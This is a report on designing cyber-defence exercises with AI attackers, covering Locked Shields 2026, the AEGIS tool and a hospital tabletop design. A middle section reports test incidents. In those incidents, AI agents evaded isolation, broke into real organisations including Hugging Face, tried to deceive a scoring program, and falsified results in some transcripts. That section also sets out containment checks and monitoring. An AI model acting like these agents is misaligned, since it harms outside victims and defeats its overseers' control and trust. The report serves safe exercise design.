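*Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026) explains that scoring programs check throughout the exercise whether each service still runs, and deduct points if it doesn't. Teams also lose points for every successful attack and earn them for good reports and forensic work. Without the downtime penalty, a team could prevent every attack by switching everything off.

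In 2026 the organisers also linked the teams' electricity supplies. The training company SANS Institute (2026) supplied a power generation system with 69 physical industrial devices and 99 virtual machines, and connected it to the transmission grid the Tallinn centre had already built. An attack on the transmission grid affected every blue team, and if one team's generator failed, the shortage spread to its neighbours. Most of the players were military cyber specialists who had never run a power plant. Tim Conway of SANS said the aim was to teach them "how you operate critical infrastructure through a successful attack".

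A tabletop planner has to calculate a cascade like this beforehand, but on a linked grid it happens by itself, including in ways the designers did not foresee. However, a weak team's failures can also hurt a strong team's results, so organisers who want to compare teams may prefer to keep the grids separate.

### What 8,000 attacks in two days means

The centre announced about 8,000 attacks over the two days, an average of 250 a day for each of the 16 teams. Assuming a ten-hour playing day, each team faced about 25 attacks an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. In the fictional hospital region, each hospital faced ten moves an hour.

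This figure measures the defenders' workload, but it does not show how fast the adversary was. Twenty-five attacks an hour could come from one program that observes, chooses and acts every two and a half minutes, or from 25 people who each spend an hour on one attack. If the defenders disconnect a server, the program finds another way in within minutes, while the people may take an hour to change their plans. To show speed, the organisers would have to publish how long the red team took to respond to the defenders' actions.

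The count is also rough. The centre gave it on the opening day, and the Estonian technology site am.ee (2026) labelled it a forecast. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, which hosted more than half of the exercise's virtual machines, later put the number at more than 8,000. None of these accounts defines an attack. If the red team tries the same stolen password on all 16 networks, that might count as one attack or 16.

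The total number of attacks has not risen with AI either. The Stack (2022) reported 8,000 attacks on 24 teams in the 2022 exercise, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That was about 167 attacks per team per day over two days. The load on each team grew by half between 2022 and 2026 only because the organisers divided the same total among fewer teams.

### The red team's plan and each side's AI tools

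The red team's plan for 2026 does not seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how closely its members followed a common script. The nearest evidence comes from a smaller exercise modelled on Locked Shields, in which 20 learners formed five blue teams. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) reports that the exercise's red team of security professionals carefully followed a fixed scenario to put the same load on every blue team.

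Tammsoo writes that automated tools carry out some of the attacks in Locked Shields, while skilled people perform the more complex ones by hand and make the red team less predictable. Event logs help determine whether each automated attack succeeded. A natural design would run the automated attacks identically against every team and let the people improvise, but Tammsoo does not say whether the organisers do this or what share of the attacks is automated.

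Attackers and defenders both had AI tools in Locked Shields 2026. A representative of the Tallinn centre told the defence publisher Janes that language models had become a "massive force multiplier" for attack and defence, one that had not existed in that form a year earlier. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes this as the exercise's most novel lesson. The representative gave no figures. am.ee reports that AI tools helped attackers find new weaknesses and helped defenders notice unusual activity.

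The published details are mostly about the defenders. In 2024, at least one blue team used AI to answer support requests from the network's simulated users. Pihelgas (2026) describes the rehearsal in March 2026, at which 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks and a research team experimented with defensive AI agents. The most specific information on the red team comes from AWS, which reports that the attackers set up more than 100 web-delivery services to disguise the traffic they used to control captured machines. This technique has nothing to do with AI. No public account seems to give the number of the 8,000 attacks that an AI system planned or carried out, so Locked Shields 2026 can't be taken as a test of defenders against an AI adversary.

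### From scripts to AI agents

Organisers automated attacks long before language models. The simplest tools emulate an attacker from a script. One of the best known, Caldera, from the American non-profit MITRE, carries out a sequence of known techniques on a live network. People have to configure each attacker's profile by hand (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*), but the organisers know what the tool will do and can repeat the same attack for every team.

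Some tools choose their next action using rules like those in the hospital region's rule table. The automated attacker in *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024), a training system for students, explores the network, breaks into a machine, works inside it, and moves on to the next. A layer of logic controls the order of these four phases, and instructors can adjust the attacker to suit the lesson.

Other researchers train attackers by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a reward when they bring it closer to a goal such as control of a server, and gradually becomes more likely to choose the actions that work. Training takes a great many attempts, and each action on a real network takes minutes, so researchers usually train the program in a simulator, where an action takes milliseconds. Tung and colleagues note that attackers trained this way often do badly on real networks. They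 also describe Lore, which uses reinforcement learning to carry out attacks in exercises, though people have to add each new technique by hand.

AI agents built on language models can read about a system and write their own commands, so they don't need a ready-made list of techniques. In late 2025 they were still unreliable at working this way. Tung and colleagues ran two agent programs, Cochise and OpenHands, both using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a network from a large exercise. Each program had three runs, and infrastructure faults ended each run after 2 to 5.5 hours. Both programs mapped the network well, but neither got beyond the first machine.

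The automated attackers made mistakes that a skilled person would not. Cochise saw that a version number didn't match and dismissed a possible way in without trying it. OpenHands broke into a machine in every run but lost its connection eight times across the runs. Each time, it repeated the same break-in and carried on exploring. A professional would have secured the connection before exploring further.

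The Zero Energy test showed that, a year later, this result no longer reflects what AI agents can do. It is still useful to an organiser who wants an attacker that beginners can beat, because an agent that breaks in through the same hole eight times gives them eight chances to notice it.

### AEGIS

AEGIS is a system for planning attacks before an exercise. Developers at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre built it because writing attacks by hand is slow. For the Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) of 2025, expert attackers needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for a three-day scenario. An attack path is the chain of steps from outside the network to a goal, such as control of the server that manages everyone's accounts.

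A real attacker discovers a network while attacking it. AEGIS starts with full access to every machine, because the organisers own them all. It then works in four stages:

1. **Scan.** Programs list the software on each machine and record which machines can reach which others.
2. **Search.** Language models look through public sources for known weaknesses in that software, and suggest configuration mistakes and deceptive emails that might also work.
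3. **Validate.** An AI agent tries each weakness separately. To prove success it has to create a file on the target machine, and a separate check confirms that the file exists, since language models are poor judges of their own success.
4. **Combine.** AEGIS looks for a chain of working steps that reaches a goal set by a person, and carries the chain out on the real network.

For the last stage, AEGIS uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that treats possible sequences of moves as branches of a tree. The program picks a promising branch, tries its next move, raises or lowers its estimate of that branch according to the result, and goes back to another branch if the move fails. An exhaustive search would take too long because each move takes 10 to 20 minutes. With ten possible moves at each of four steps, there would be 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 moves, which would take almost 116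 days at 15 minutes each.

Tung and colleagues say that AEGIS reduces preparation from months to days. The direction of this claim is believable, but the two sides of the comparison were not the same size:

| | AEGIS path A | AEGIS path B | Human path, state-style attacker | Human path, criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines taken over | 3 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Attack phases covered, out of seven | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
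| Longest chain from machine to machine | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The human authors spread their attacks across many machines at once and found ways to stay in the network, neither of which AEGIS can do. People also had to help AEGIS disguise its attack files from security software. A fair estimate of the saving would count this human work and compare attack paths of similar size.

The developers measured training value by having players rate the attacks. Six blue teams each faced two human-written scenarios and one from AEGIS over three days. The next day, players filled in a 12-item questionnaire on how much they had learned, how engaged they had been, and how believable and challenging each scenario was. They did not know which scenario came from AEGIS. Of the 129 players, 84 answered, and the analysis used 75 of the responses.

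The ratings differed by an average of at most 0.04 standard deviations on each of the four measures. The developers had decided to treat any difference smaller than half a standard deviation as equivalent. These results suggest that simpler attacks may be good enough for training.

Another explanation is that the questionnaire can't measure what players learned from the larger attacks. They reported only what they believed they had learned, and nobody tested whether they defended a network better afterwards. The players who faced 28 captured machines may have learned something about priorities that they couldn't express in a rating. An organiser could check by giving both groups an unfamiliar attack a month later and timing how long each takes to notice it.

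AEGIS also doesn't provide an adaptive adversary. It finds a path before play, so the blue team faces a machine-written script. It is therefore most useful to organisers who want many different scripts. It can also reveal shortcuts. Before CIDeX 2025, it found open connections and default passwords that the builders had left by accident, which a free-roaming agent might have used to bypass the whole planned scenario.

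### Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords, an exercise from the same Tallinn centre, trains attackers. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) reported that it took place before Locked Shields and prepared specialists for that exercise's red team. By 2025 it had grown to about 240 participants under two cyber headquarters, each representing a fictional nation, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (ERR News, 2025).

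*Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides by the exercise's two directors, describes an initial experiment with AI as a planning assistant in the 2025 exercise. Military staff planned an operation without AI, then with freely available language models that ran on the centre's own server and could look up the scenario documents and NATO doctrine. The directors report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people several hours to compile, although experts still had to check the output for errors and gaps. The slides give no measure of the quality of the plans. Because the staff used AI second, any improvement might also have come from having already worked through the problem.

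NATO's Crossed Swords exercise introduced AI agents a year later. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) announced the start of the 2026 exercise in early November. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* (2026) reports that participants in a new training course built, deployed and evaluated AI agents for cyber operations. They used Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for giving approved security organisations access to its cyber models. Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) adds that people worked as operators alongside the agents, with an emphasis on human supervision.

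So far only announcements seem to exist, and they mostly repeat a statement from OpenAI, which supplied the technology. They do not report how often the agents succeeded or needed an operator to step in, or whether a human team would have done better. The course could still matter for Locked Shields, because if that exercise still draws its red team from Crossed Swords, some of its attackers will now know how to run agents.

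### Tests that measure only the attacker

AI companies and government institutes also run AI agents on cyber ranges, but they do so to measure the agents. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's test The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack. Its completion rate measures how well a model attacks, but doesn't show how people would cope with that model or what they would learn from it. Zero Energy, the institute's harder test, had no active defender.

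An active defender matters in a long attack because small reductions in the attacker's success rate at each step compound. An attacker that gets one try at each of 32 steps and succeeds 98% of the time will complete all of them in 0.98³², or about 52%, of its runs. If a blue team lowers the success rate at each step to 95%, the completion rate falls to about 19%. Real agents can improve their odds by retrying. Defenders can also cut off a whole route at once, which helps them more.

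Organisers can turn such a test into an exercise by adding a blue team and recording the step at which the team first notices the attack, the step at which the team stops it, and the time between them. They should also run the attacker several times with nobody defending. If it usually gets stuck at step 12 by itself, stopping it there is only weak evidence that the team's defence worked.

### The attack-rate throttle

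A blue team that loses its whole network in the first ten minutes has nothing left to practise on. Organisers therefore need a throttle, a setting that limits how often an automated attacker can act.

Suppose a hospital enters a blue team on a range where an AI agent makes 25 attacks an hour, the rate estimated for Locked Shields. One attack in five damages a machine, and the team can repair four machines an hour, so it is eight machines behind after eight hours. At 20 attacks an hour, the team would just keep up. At 60, it would probably give up by noon, and if it continued it would be 64 machines behind after eight hours.

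A sensible procedure is to start at an attack rate the team can manage and raise it every hour until the backlog begins to grow. The attack rate at that point is a more useful result than the total number of attacks, because the hospital can compare it with next year's or find out whether another technician or a faster way of restoring machines would raise it.

The throttle should control the number of agents separately from how long each agent waits between moves. One agent acting every 2.4 minutes and five agents each acting every 12 minutes both produce 25 attacks an hour. The single agent tests whether defenders can respond before its next move, while the five agents test whether defenders can divide their attention.

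In each adversary cycle, the wait should come before the agent looks at the network. If the agent looks, waits ten minutes and then acts on what it saw, it will attack servers that the defenders have already disconnected and seem clumsier than it is. The length of the wait should also vary a little, or the defenders will learn the timing and work during the waits.

The exercise report has to state the throttle's setting. A statement that "the team kept its services running against an AI attacker" could badly mislead a hospital board if the organisers had slowed the attacker to a tenth of its normal speed. Once the day's training is over, the organisers can run a final hour without the throttle to show the board the difference it makes.

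### Noise and resets

On a real network, defenders have to find the attack among harmless activity, such as people reading email and programs making backups. Exercise organisers call this activity noise. An empty range has none, so all the activity on it comes from the attacker. Organisers have long had trouble simulating noise, and Kasak listed legitimate traffic and simulated users among the unsolved problems of Locked Shields 2013.

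The network recordings that Dijk and colleagues published from the rehearsal for Locked Shields 2024 show how noisy a large exercise now is. Harmless traffic stayed at around a million connections an hour, and only 372 of some 13,000 addresses on the network belonged to the red team. A widely used detection program raised many alarms when no attack was under way. At that volume of traffic, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless connection in a thousand produces about 1,000 false alarms an hour. By comparison, at the rate estimated for 2026, the 16 teams together faced about 400 real attacks an hour.

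When the attacker is an AI, the simulated background activity also needs to include some fast, harmless automation. If the simulated users all work at human pace and only the attacker acts several times a minute, defenders can find it by its speed alone. That method would fail in a hospital where legitimate software agents update records all night.

Resetting means restoring the range to a known state so that the exercise can start again. At Locked Shields, SANS restored and checked every component of its power system overnight. One reset a day may be enough with a human red team, but a fast attacker can wreck a network early in the day, so how often people can practise depends on the reset time. In an eight-hour day, a 30-minute attack followed by a 90-minute reset allows four rounds. A ten-minute reset allows twelve.

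Virtual machines are quick to restore from stored copies, while physical equipment may need someone to check it by hand. An organiser with both could use the virtual part for short repeated rounds and save the physical part for one long round at the end. Before each reset, the organisers should copy both sides' logs, because the reset erases them and players need them for the discussion afterwards. They also have to decide whether the attacking agent keeps its notes, because if they reset only the network, the agent begins the second round with everything it learned in the first.

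### Whether defenders may use AI agents

Banning defenders from using AI would make an exercise unrealistic for teams that use it at work, but allowing it without limits can hide what the people themselves can do. A good compromise is to run the same attack under different rules. In one round the defenders have only their ordinary tools, in another an AI system may advise them, and in a third it may act by itself, for example by disconnecting a machine. Half of the teams should play the rounds in the opposite order to avoid the problem in the planning experiment at Crossed Swords.

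Little independent evidence shows how much AI helps defenders in a live-fire exercise. In *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026), the robot security company Alias Robotics claims that its language model supported more than 60 analysts at Locked Shields 2026 and helped them recover a fully compromised cloud system in 14 minutes. The company sells the model and reports no comparison with a team that worked without it.

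Pihelgas reports a more modest and more useful finding from an experiment in the March rehearsal. Several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each found it separately, at slightly different times. If the first agent had alerted the others, they could have responded much sooner. Organisers can test for this by planting one weakness in many machines and measuring how long word of its discovery takes to reach the last of them. The test works equally well for people.

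### Human learning or a contest between machines

If both sides are allowed to use autonomous agents, people could end up just watching. Dijk and colleagues propose using such contests for research, on a range where automated attackers and defenders could play each other as often as needed. Researchers now have few chances to test automated defences and can't repeat a test exactly, because Locked Shields takes place only once a year and human attackers are hard to find. The range would be a good way to compare two defensive programs, because both could face the same attack hundreds of times.

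Exercise results might not carry over to a real network. Dijk and colleagues warn that real attacks are subtler than those in exercises and use a wider range of methods. A defensive program could also become very good at beating one attacker on one range but fail elsewhere, just as attackers trained in a simulator often fail outside it.

People would learn little from watching an automated defence, and the declared purpose of Locked Shields is for them to learn. NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes scoring as a way to measure and motivate teams whose shared goal is stronger defence across borders. Even if software soon blocks attacks faster than people can, somebody has to notice when it is wrong. Dijk and colleagues point out that a fully automated defence has no person who could catch a language model's invented facts.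 It is hard to see how people would acquire that judgement without defending a network themselves.

Tammsoo interviewed members of four of the 18 blue teams at Locked Shields 2024 and concluded that successful teams combined good automation with well-organised communication and a flexible division of work. Four teams are too few to prove this, and the interviews took place about nine months after the exercise. Still, the interviewees described poor communication as one of the main difficulties, and a faster detection program wouldn't have solved it.

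An organiser with a single range can use it for both purposes. Automated attackers and defenders can run against each other overnight, with a person on watch because AI agents have escaped from test networks. In the morning, the blue team can face the two or three attacks that the automated defence handled worst, at a speed that gives people time to think.

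## Keeping an AI attacker inside the exercise

A scripted attack tool can only do what its author wrote, so if the next server on its list has gone, it reports an error and stops. An AI agent looks for another way to reach its goal, which makes it a better adversary on a cyber range but also a risk to people outside the range. Suppose the organisers tell an agent to make a simulated hospital's records unavailable, and the blue team blocks every route the organisers planned for. If a technician's laptop connects the range to the real hospital, the agent may go on to attack the hospital itself. In several tests in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations.

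### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access, but many got round both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found at OpenAI. Two of them were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

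According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents mentioned on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags anyway. But they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, so they looked for a way to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

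Accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI still says that searching for solutions online was a primary driver. METR's explanation has better support, because its researchers had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI also agrees that in many cases agents kept attacking after they had held the correct flag for days. But the researchers had only six days on site, and OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. The researchers also left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and say these agents made errors.

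### What a scenario writer can take from the attack

A planner who picks from the usual list of attackers would not come up with this adversary, because the attack was not motivated by money, secrets or a grievance against the victim. Even one of the investigators called the incident "absolutely wild" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

The agents' coordination was just as unusual. No person or program had organised it. One agent with an impossible task left a request for help, and three hours later 53 agents were posting. Some became coordinators and handed out work. Others ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing jobs, but they also overwrote each other's work and argued about it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began joined in, often after noting that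 it was outside their task. A few refused. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why. The attack faded before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

The hospital's planner could use both features. Suppose the software supplier scores its record-merging agents automatically, and several of them break into the hospital's systems to find out how the scoring works. The managers would see an intruder that ignores patient records and payments but copies every file with "test" in its name. A later inject could reveal a shared folder of short messages between agents from different hospitals. Players will lose time if they wait for a ransom note instead of asking what the agents are trying to achieve. Asking may lead them to have the supplier switch off the scoring, a remedy that would not work against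 criminals.

If every planner copies this scenario, it too will become familiar. Its motive and coordination are more useful as new entries in a morphological table.

### Tests that reached real organisations by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, which tests models for several AI developers. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

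In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real website, and Claude broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the last run, a newer model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped on its own once it concluded that the company was real. The oldest of the three models had reached the same conclusion about its target but carried on. Anthropic had contacted two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

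Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and The Record reported that Meta had confirmed Irregular's involvement. There is weaker evidence about Google, which a page on the job site Simplify lists with the other three companies. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single scenario, in which its staff failed to notice that an invented company name matched a real web address. This can't explain every incident, because Anthropic says its three came from three different scenarios.

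In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations even though nothing was misconfigured. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, apparently without harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. The agents had been told which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the internet.

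### From capability tests to exercises

All of these were capability tests, not preparedness exercises, and some of the conditions that made the tests dangerous would be unusual in an exercise. Testers may run a model thousands of times, with nobody watching most of the runs, and they switch off safeguards to see its full ability. A live-fire exercise lasts a few days, needs far fewer agents and has a control cell watching. Its organisers can choose a weaker model, or keep any safeguards that still let it attack the range. OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

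Other conditions from OpenAI's test do also apply to exercises. The agents in that test looked for other routes because their tasks were impossible. Defenders on a range try to make the attacker's task impossible, so the better they do, the more reason the agent has to look for another route. An exercise may also have more outside connections than a test, since blue teams often join from their own offices. And an agent trying to get a good result may attack the scoring programs.

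Organisers cannot derive a usable probability from these cases. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500, while AISI's ten out of 122 are about one in twelve. If the exercise for the region of twelve hospitals used one agent per hospital, the chance of at least one incident would be about 1 in 2,000 at Anthropic's rate and 64% at AISI's. Anthropic counted break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action. AISI had also given its agents internet access, which an organiser can withhold.

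### Seven checks

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out practices for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Irregular has promised a white paper on running such tests securely. Exercise organisers can borrow Anthropic's practices, but many exercises would fall outside their scope because they do not cover customers who use its safeguarded public models. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026) advised organisations on everyday use of AI agents, including limiting what the agents are permitted to do.

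The checks below draw on Anthropic's guidance and on what went wrong in the 2026 cases. An organiser should make them in this order:

1. Close every route to outside networks. By default, Anthropic allows only the connection to the model itself, and it wants testers to verify this before every evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. An exercise organiser should include the blue teams' own connections in the check.

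2. Remove real credentials and the names of real organisations. Irregular points out that new web addresses appear constantly, so a name that was free last year may now belong to someone. Addresses ending in ".test" avoid the problem because nobody can register them. Players should not reuse their work passwords on the range.

3. Set up an independent monitor. It should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic from a machine that the agent can't reach. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained actions or results that agents had falsified, so the agent's own log is not enough. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

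4. Test the stop procedure. During the rehearsal, someone should trigger the alarm without warning and time how long it takes until the last agent stops. Programs that an agent has started may keep running without it, as some did in OpenAI's test, so the procedure has to cut off the machines as well as the model.

5. Limit the run time and the number of agents. Some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to run for days. An exercise could use one agent per simulated hospital and end every run when the players go home. The agents should have no shared storage unless the scenario requires them to cooperate.

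6. Name a person with authority to halt. This person should not need permission and should not be the exercise director, who has hundreds of people waiting and every reason to continue. At OpenAI, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how serious this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs.

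7. Prepare notice to third parties. Before play, the organisers should tell the cloud host, the model's supplier and the national cyber agency when the exercise will run, and collect numbers that somebody answers at night. Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and notified the victims on Monday. A hospital under attack would want to hear within the hour.

The faster the attacking agents act, the faster the exercise must be able to stop them. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On a range where twelve agents each act every six minutes, the agents could make another 60 moves in that time. Any contact with an address outside the range should therefore end the run automatically, and people can decide afterwards whether it was harmless. A false alarm would interrupt the players only briefly.

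Telling the agent in its instructions that nothing is real can prevent refusals, but on a live range it may lead the agent to treat a real company as part of the game, as Claude did. Anthropic now recommends listing what is in and out of scope, and giving orders, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment. It also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved. Exercise organisers can't guarantee this, because the blue team may make the task impossible, so they should tell the agent to stop and report if it gets stuck.

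### Isolation against realism

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) warns that a test without internet access may no longer represent a realistic risk, since real attackers are usually online. Irregular makes the same argument. AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

This argument is stronger for a capability test than for an exercise. A tester who cuts off the internet may underestimate the model and approve a dangerous release. In an exercise, the defenders mostly see what arrives on their own network, so an attack looks much the same to them whether the agent downloaded its tool from the internet or used a local copy. Organisers can therefore copy software libraries and manuals onto the range, and add invented staff pages for the agent to search before it writes a fraudulent email.

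An agent on a sealed range can't read about a flaw published that morning, or rent a server abroad when the defenders block its first one. A member of the control cell could supply such things on request, but an agent that makes three requests an hour, each taking ten minutes to check, spends half its time waiting and no longer represents a machine-speed adversary. The organisers can avoid most of the delay by loading likely tools beforehand.

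Anthropic's guidance allows tests with internet access if the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. This is difficult on a cyber range, where most of the agent's actions look like attacks even when it stays in scope. Irregular reports that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. OpenAI (2026) says that AISI contained its incident about an hour after detecting it, but the test had started three days earlier. An organiser training hospital staff would gain too little from an open internet connection to justify this risk.

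## A worked exercise, and checks on whether it represented the threat

The tabletop exercise below illustrates how a planner can combine these methods in one day for the region of twelve hospitals. The region, the gang and the results are invented, and the attack proceeds at the rates already used for the region. No AI agent runs during the exercise.

The exercise tests whether a duty manager with written standing orders can contain a machine-speed attack before the crisis board can meet. Real hospitals have begun to plan for such attacks. CHAI (2026), an American non-profit coalition on AI in health care, announced in August that a group of nearly 100 members would write playbooks on the cyber risks of the most advanced models by the end of the year. Scott Dresen, head of information security at Corewell Health in Michigan, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be ‘at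 the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* that his organisation plans to withstand and recover from fast automated attacks as well as prevent them.

The planner could have used a ransomware attack on a single hospital, like the 350-bed one in the teaching exercise *Beyond the Firewall*. That would have been easier to run, but the hospital would not have had to compete with others for help.

### The design

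| Element | Choice | Reason | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A ransomware gang's AI agents enter all twelve hospitals through their shared supplier and act every six minutes | The board needs 90 minutes to act, so each agent makes 15 moves first | A 30-minute cycle, which has better evidence but leaves the board only three moves behind |
| Broken assumption | There is time to decide | Play always stopped while the board talked in past exercises | Forged phone calls as well, which would make a failure harder to explain |
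| Midday player | A duty manager who did not help to write the orders | She has to act on the written words alone | The board, whose members know what they meant |
| Who plays the adversary | A spreadsheet makes the routine moves, and two outsiders review the gang's plan every half hour | People cannot choose 120 moves an hour | A language model that chooses every move, which nobody could check in time |
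| Adaptation rules | The region's rule table, with random numbers drawn in advance | The control cell can repeat the attack exactly | A branching script, which would miss most of the duty manager's choices |
| Stop rule | Anyone who says "real emergency" ends play at once | The players are still responsible for patients | A decision by the exercise director, who has reasons to continue |

The planner removes the two rows about email from the rule table, because an agent that reads the board's messages would break a second assumption. The region's past exercises have already included simultaneous incidents, scarce help and an attacker who returned after a repair. So if the players fail this time, speed is the most likely cause.

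The other specification entries come from the earlier central setting, except that the agents need human approval only for blackmail.

| Time | What happens | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Players write down the events they expect | Not yet running |
| 09:30 | An engineer explains how an agent gets from the supplier into a hospital | Slowed, with 30 minutes for one six-minute cycle |
| 10:00 | The board writes standing orders | Not yet running |
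| 12:00 | The duty manager faces the attack while the board watches in silence | Continuous, at real speed |
| 13:30 | Players have lunch, and the control cell replays the attack | Stopped |
| 14:30 | The board deals with the consequences | Jumps to 18:00 |
| 16:00 | Everyone discusses the day | Stopped |

The board should include more than managers and IT staff. GNYHA's *Cyber Disruption Toolkit* (2024), written for hospitals in the New York area, also lists clinical teams, public affairs, legal, risk management, finance and security. Clinical staff matter most in the morning, because they know which work stops when a system stops. Josephson (2026), in *The next cybersecurity test is whether care can continue*, advises hospitals to map the work that depends on outside systems and decide how to reconnect. Each order to disconnect something should therefore state who may reconnect it and on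 what evidence.

The afternoon depends on what the duty manager did at midday. If she disconnected the supplier by 12:30, the hospitals have been working on paper for more than five hours, and the gang has threatened to publish patient records. If she never disconnected it, the control cell opens the afternoon with a backlog of 36 incidents.

Three sample injects show how the parts differ:

| Game time | Recipient | Inject | Purpose |
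|---|---|---|---|
| 12:20 | Duty manager | "Two wards cannot open patient files. The account that locked them belongs to the software supplier." | Gives her enough evidence to use the order |
| 12:40, if she disconnects only single servers | Duty manager | "The infected server has been off since 12:30, and the ward's other files are safe." | Gives her a report that was true until the agent moved at 12:36 |
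| 18:00, if the records are offline | Board | "A surgeon wants to send a patient's X-ray to another hospital by WhatsApp. May she?" | Makes the board weigh privacy against care |

The last inject is based on a real incident. *When all computers shut down* reports that an Irish orthopaedic service under cyberattack transferred patients using printed scans, secure messages and sometimes WhatsApp, whose use Israeli data law would have prohibited.

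*Wargames as Data* (2023) describes a trade-off between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and the players' engagement. At midday the board only watches, which sacrifices some engagement but lets the control cell repeat the attack. A longer exercise would be more realistic. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes one at a German university hospital, where staff rehearsed the first 72 hours of a total IT failure, but they first spent eight months studying every computer-dependent process and writing paper substitutes where necessary.

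### Checking the adversary's speed, breadth and adaptation

Organisers usually measure how the players perform. Hurley, in *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, reports a software company's advice to set success criteria in advance, using measures such as response time and whether staff alerted the right people. A team can do well on both because the simulated attack was paused until it responded, so organisers also need to check whether the simulated adversary represented the threat.

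The region wants to know whether a duty manager can act in time, and the answer depends on how fast the agents moved, so their speed had to be realistic. Realism is probably not essential for most other details, such as whether the hospital's logo appears on the emails. The 16 specialists in the study *Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* did not consider fidelity essential, although they agreed that clear objectives, good facilitation and good debriefing were critical.

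People who did not design the exercise should make the checks. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) recommends an independent review board with real authority over a game's assumptions, adjudication and analysis. Two planners from a neighbouring region could do this job for the hospitals.

To check speed, the reviewers compare the log of the agents' moves with the specification. If the duty manager cut off the supplier at 12:30, each of the twelve agents should have made five moves, or 60 in total. If the log shows only 36, the agents took ten minutes per cycle instead of six, perhaps because somebody paused the spreadsheet to answer questions. The fix is to give the questions to another person and rerun the half hour. If there is no time for that, the report must give the speed as ten minutes per cycle. The reviewers should also check the longest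 gap between moves, because an average can hide an agent that stopped whenever the duty manager was thinking.

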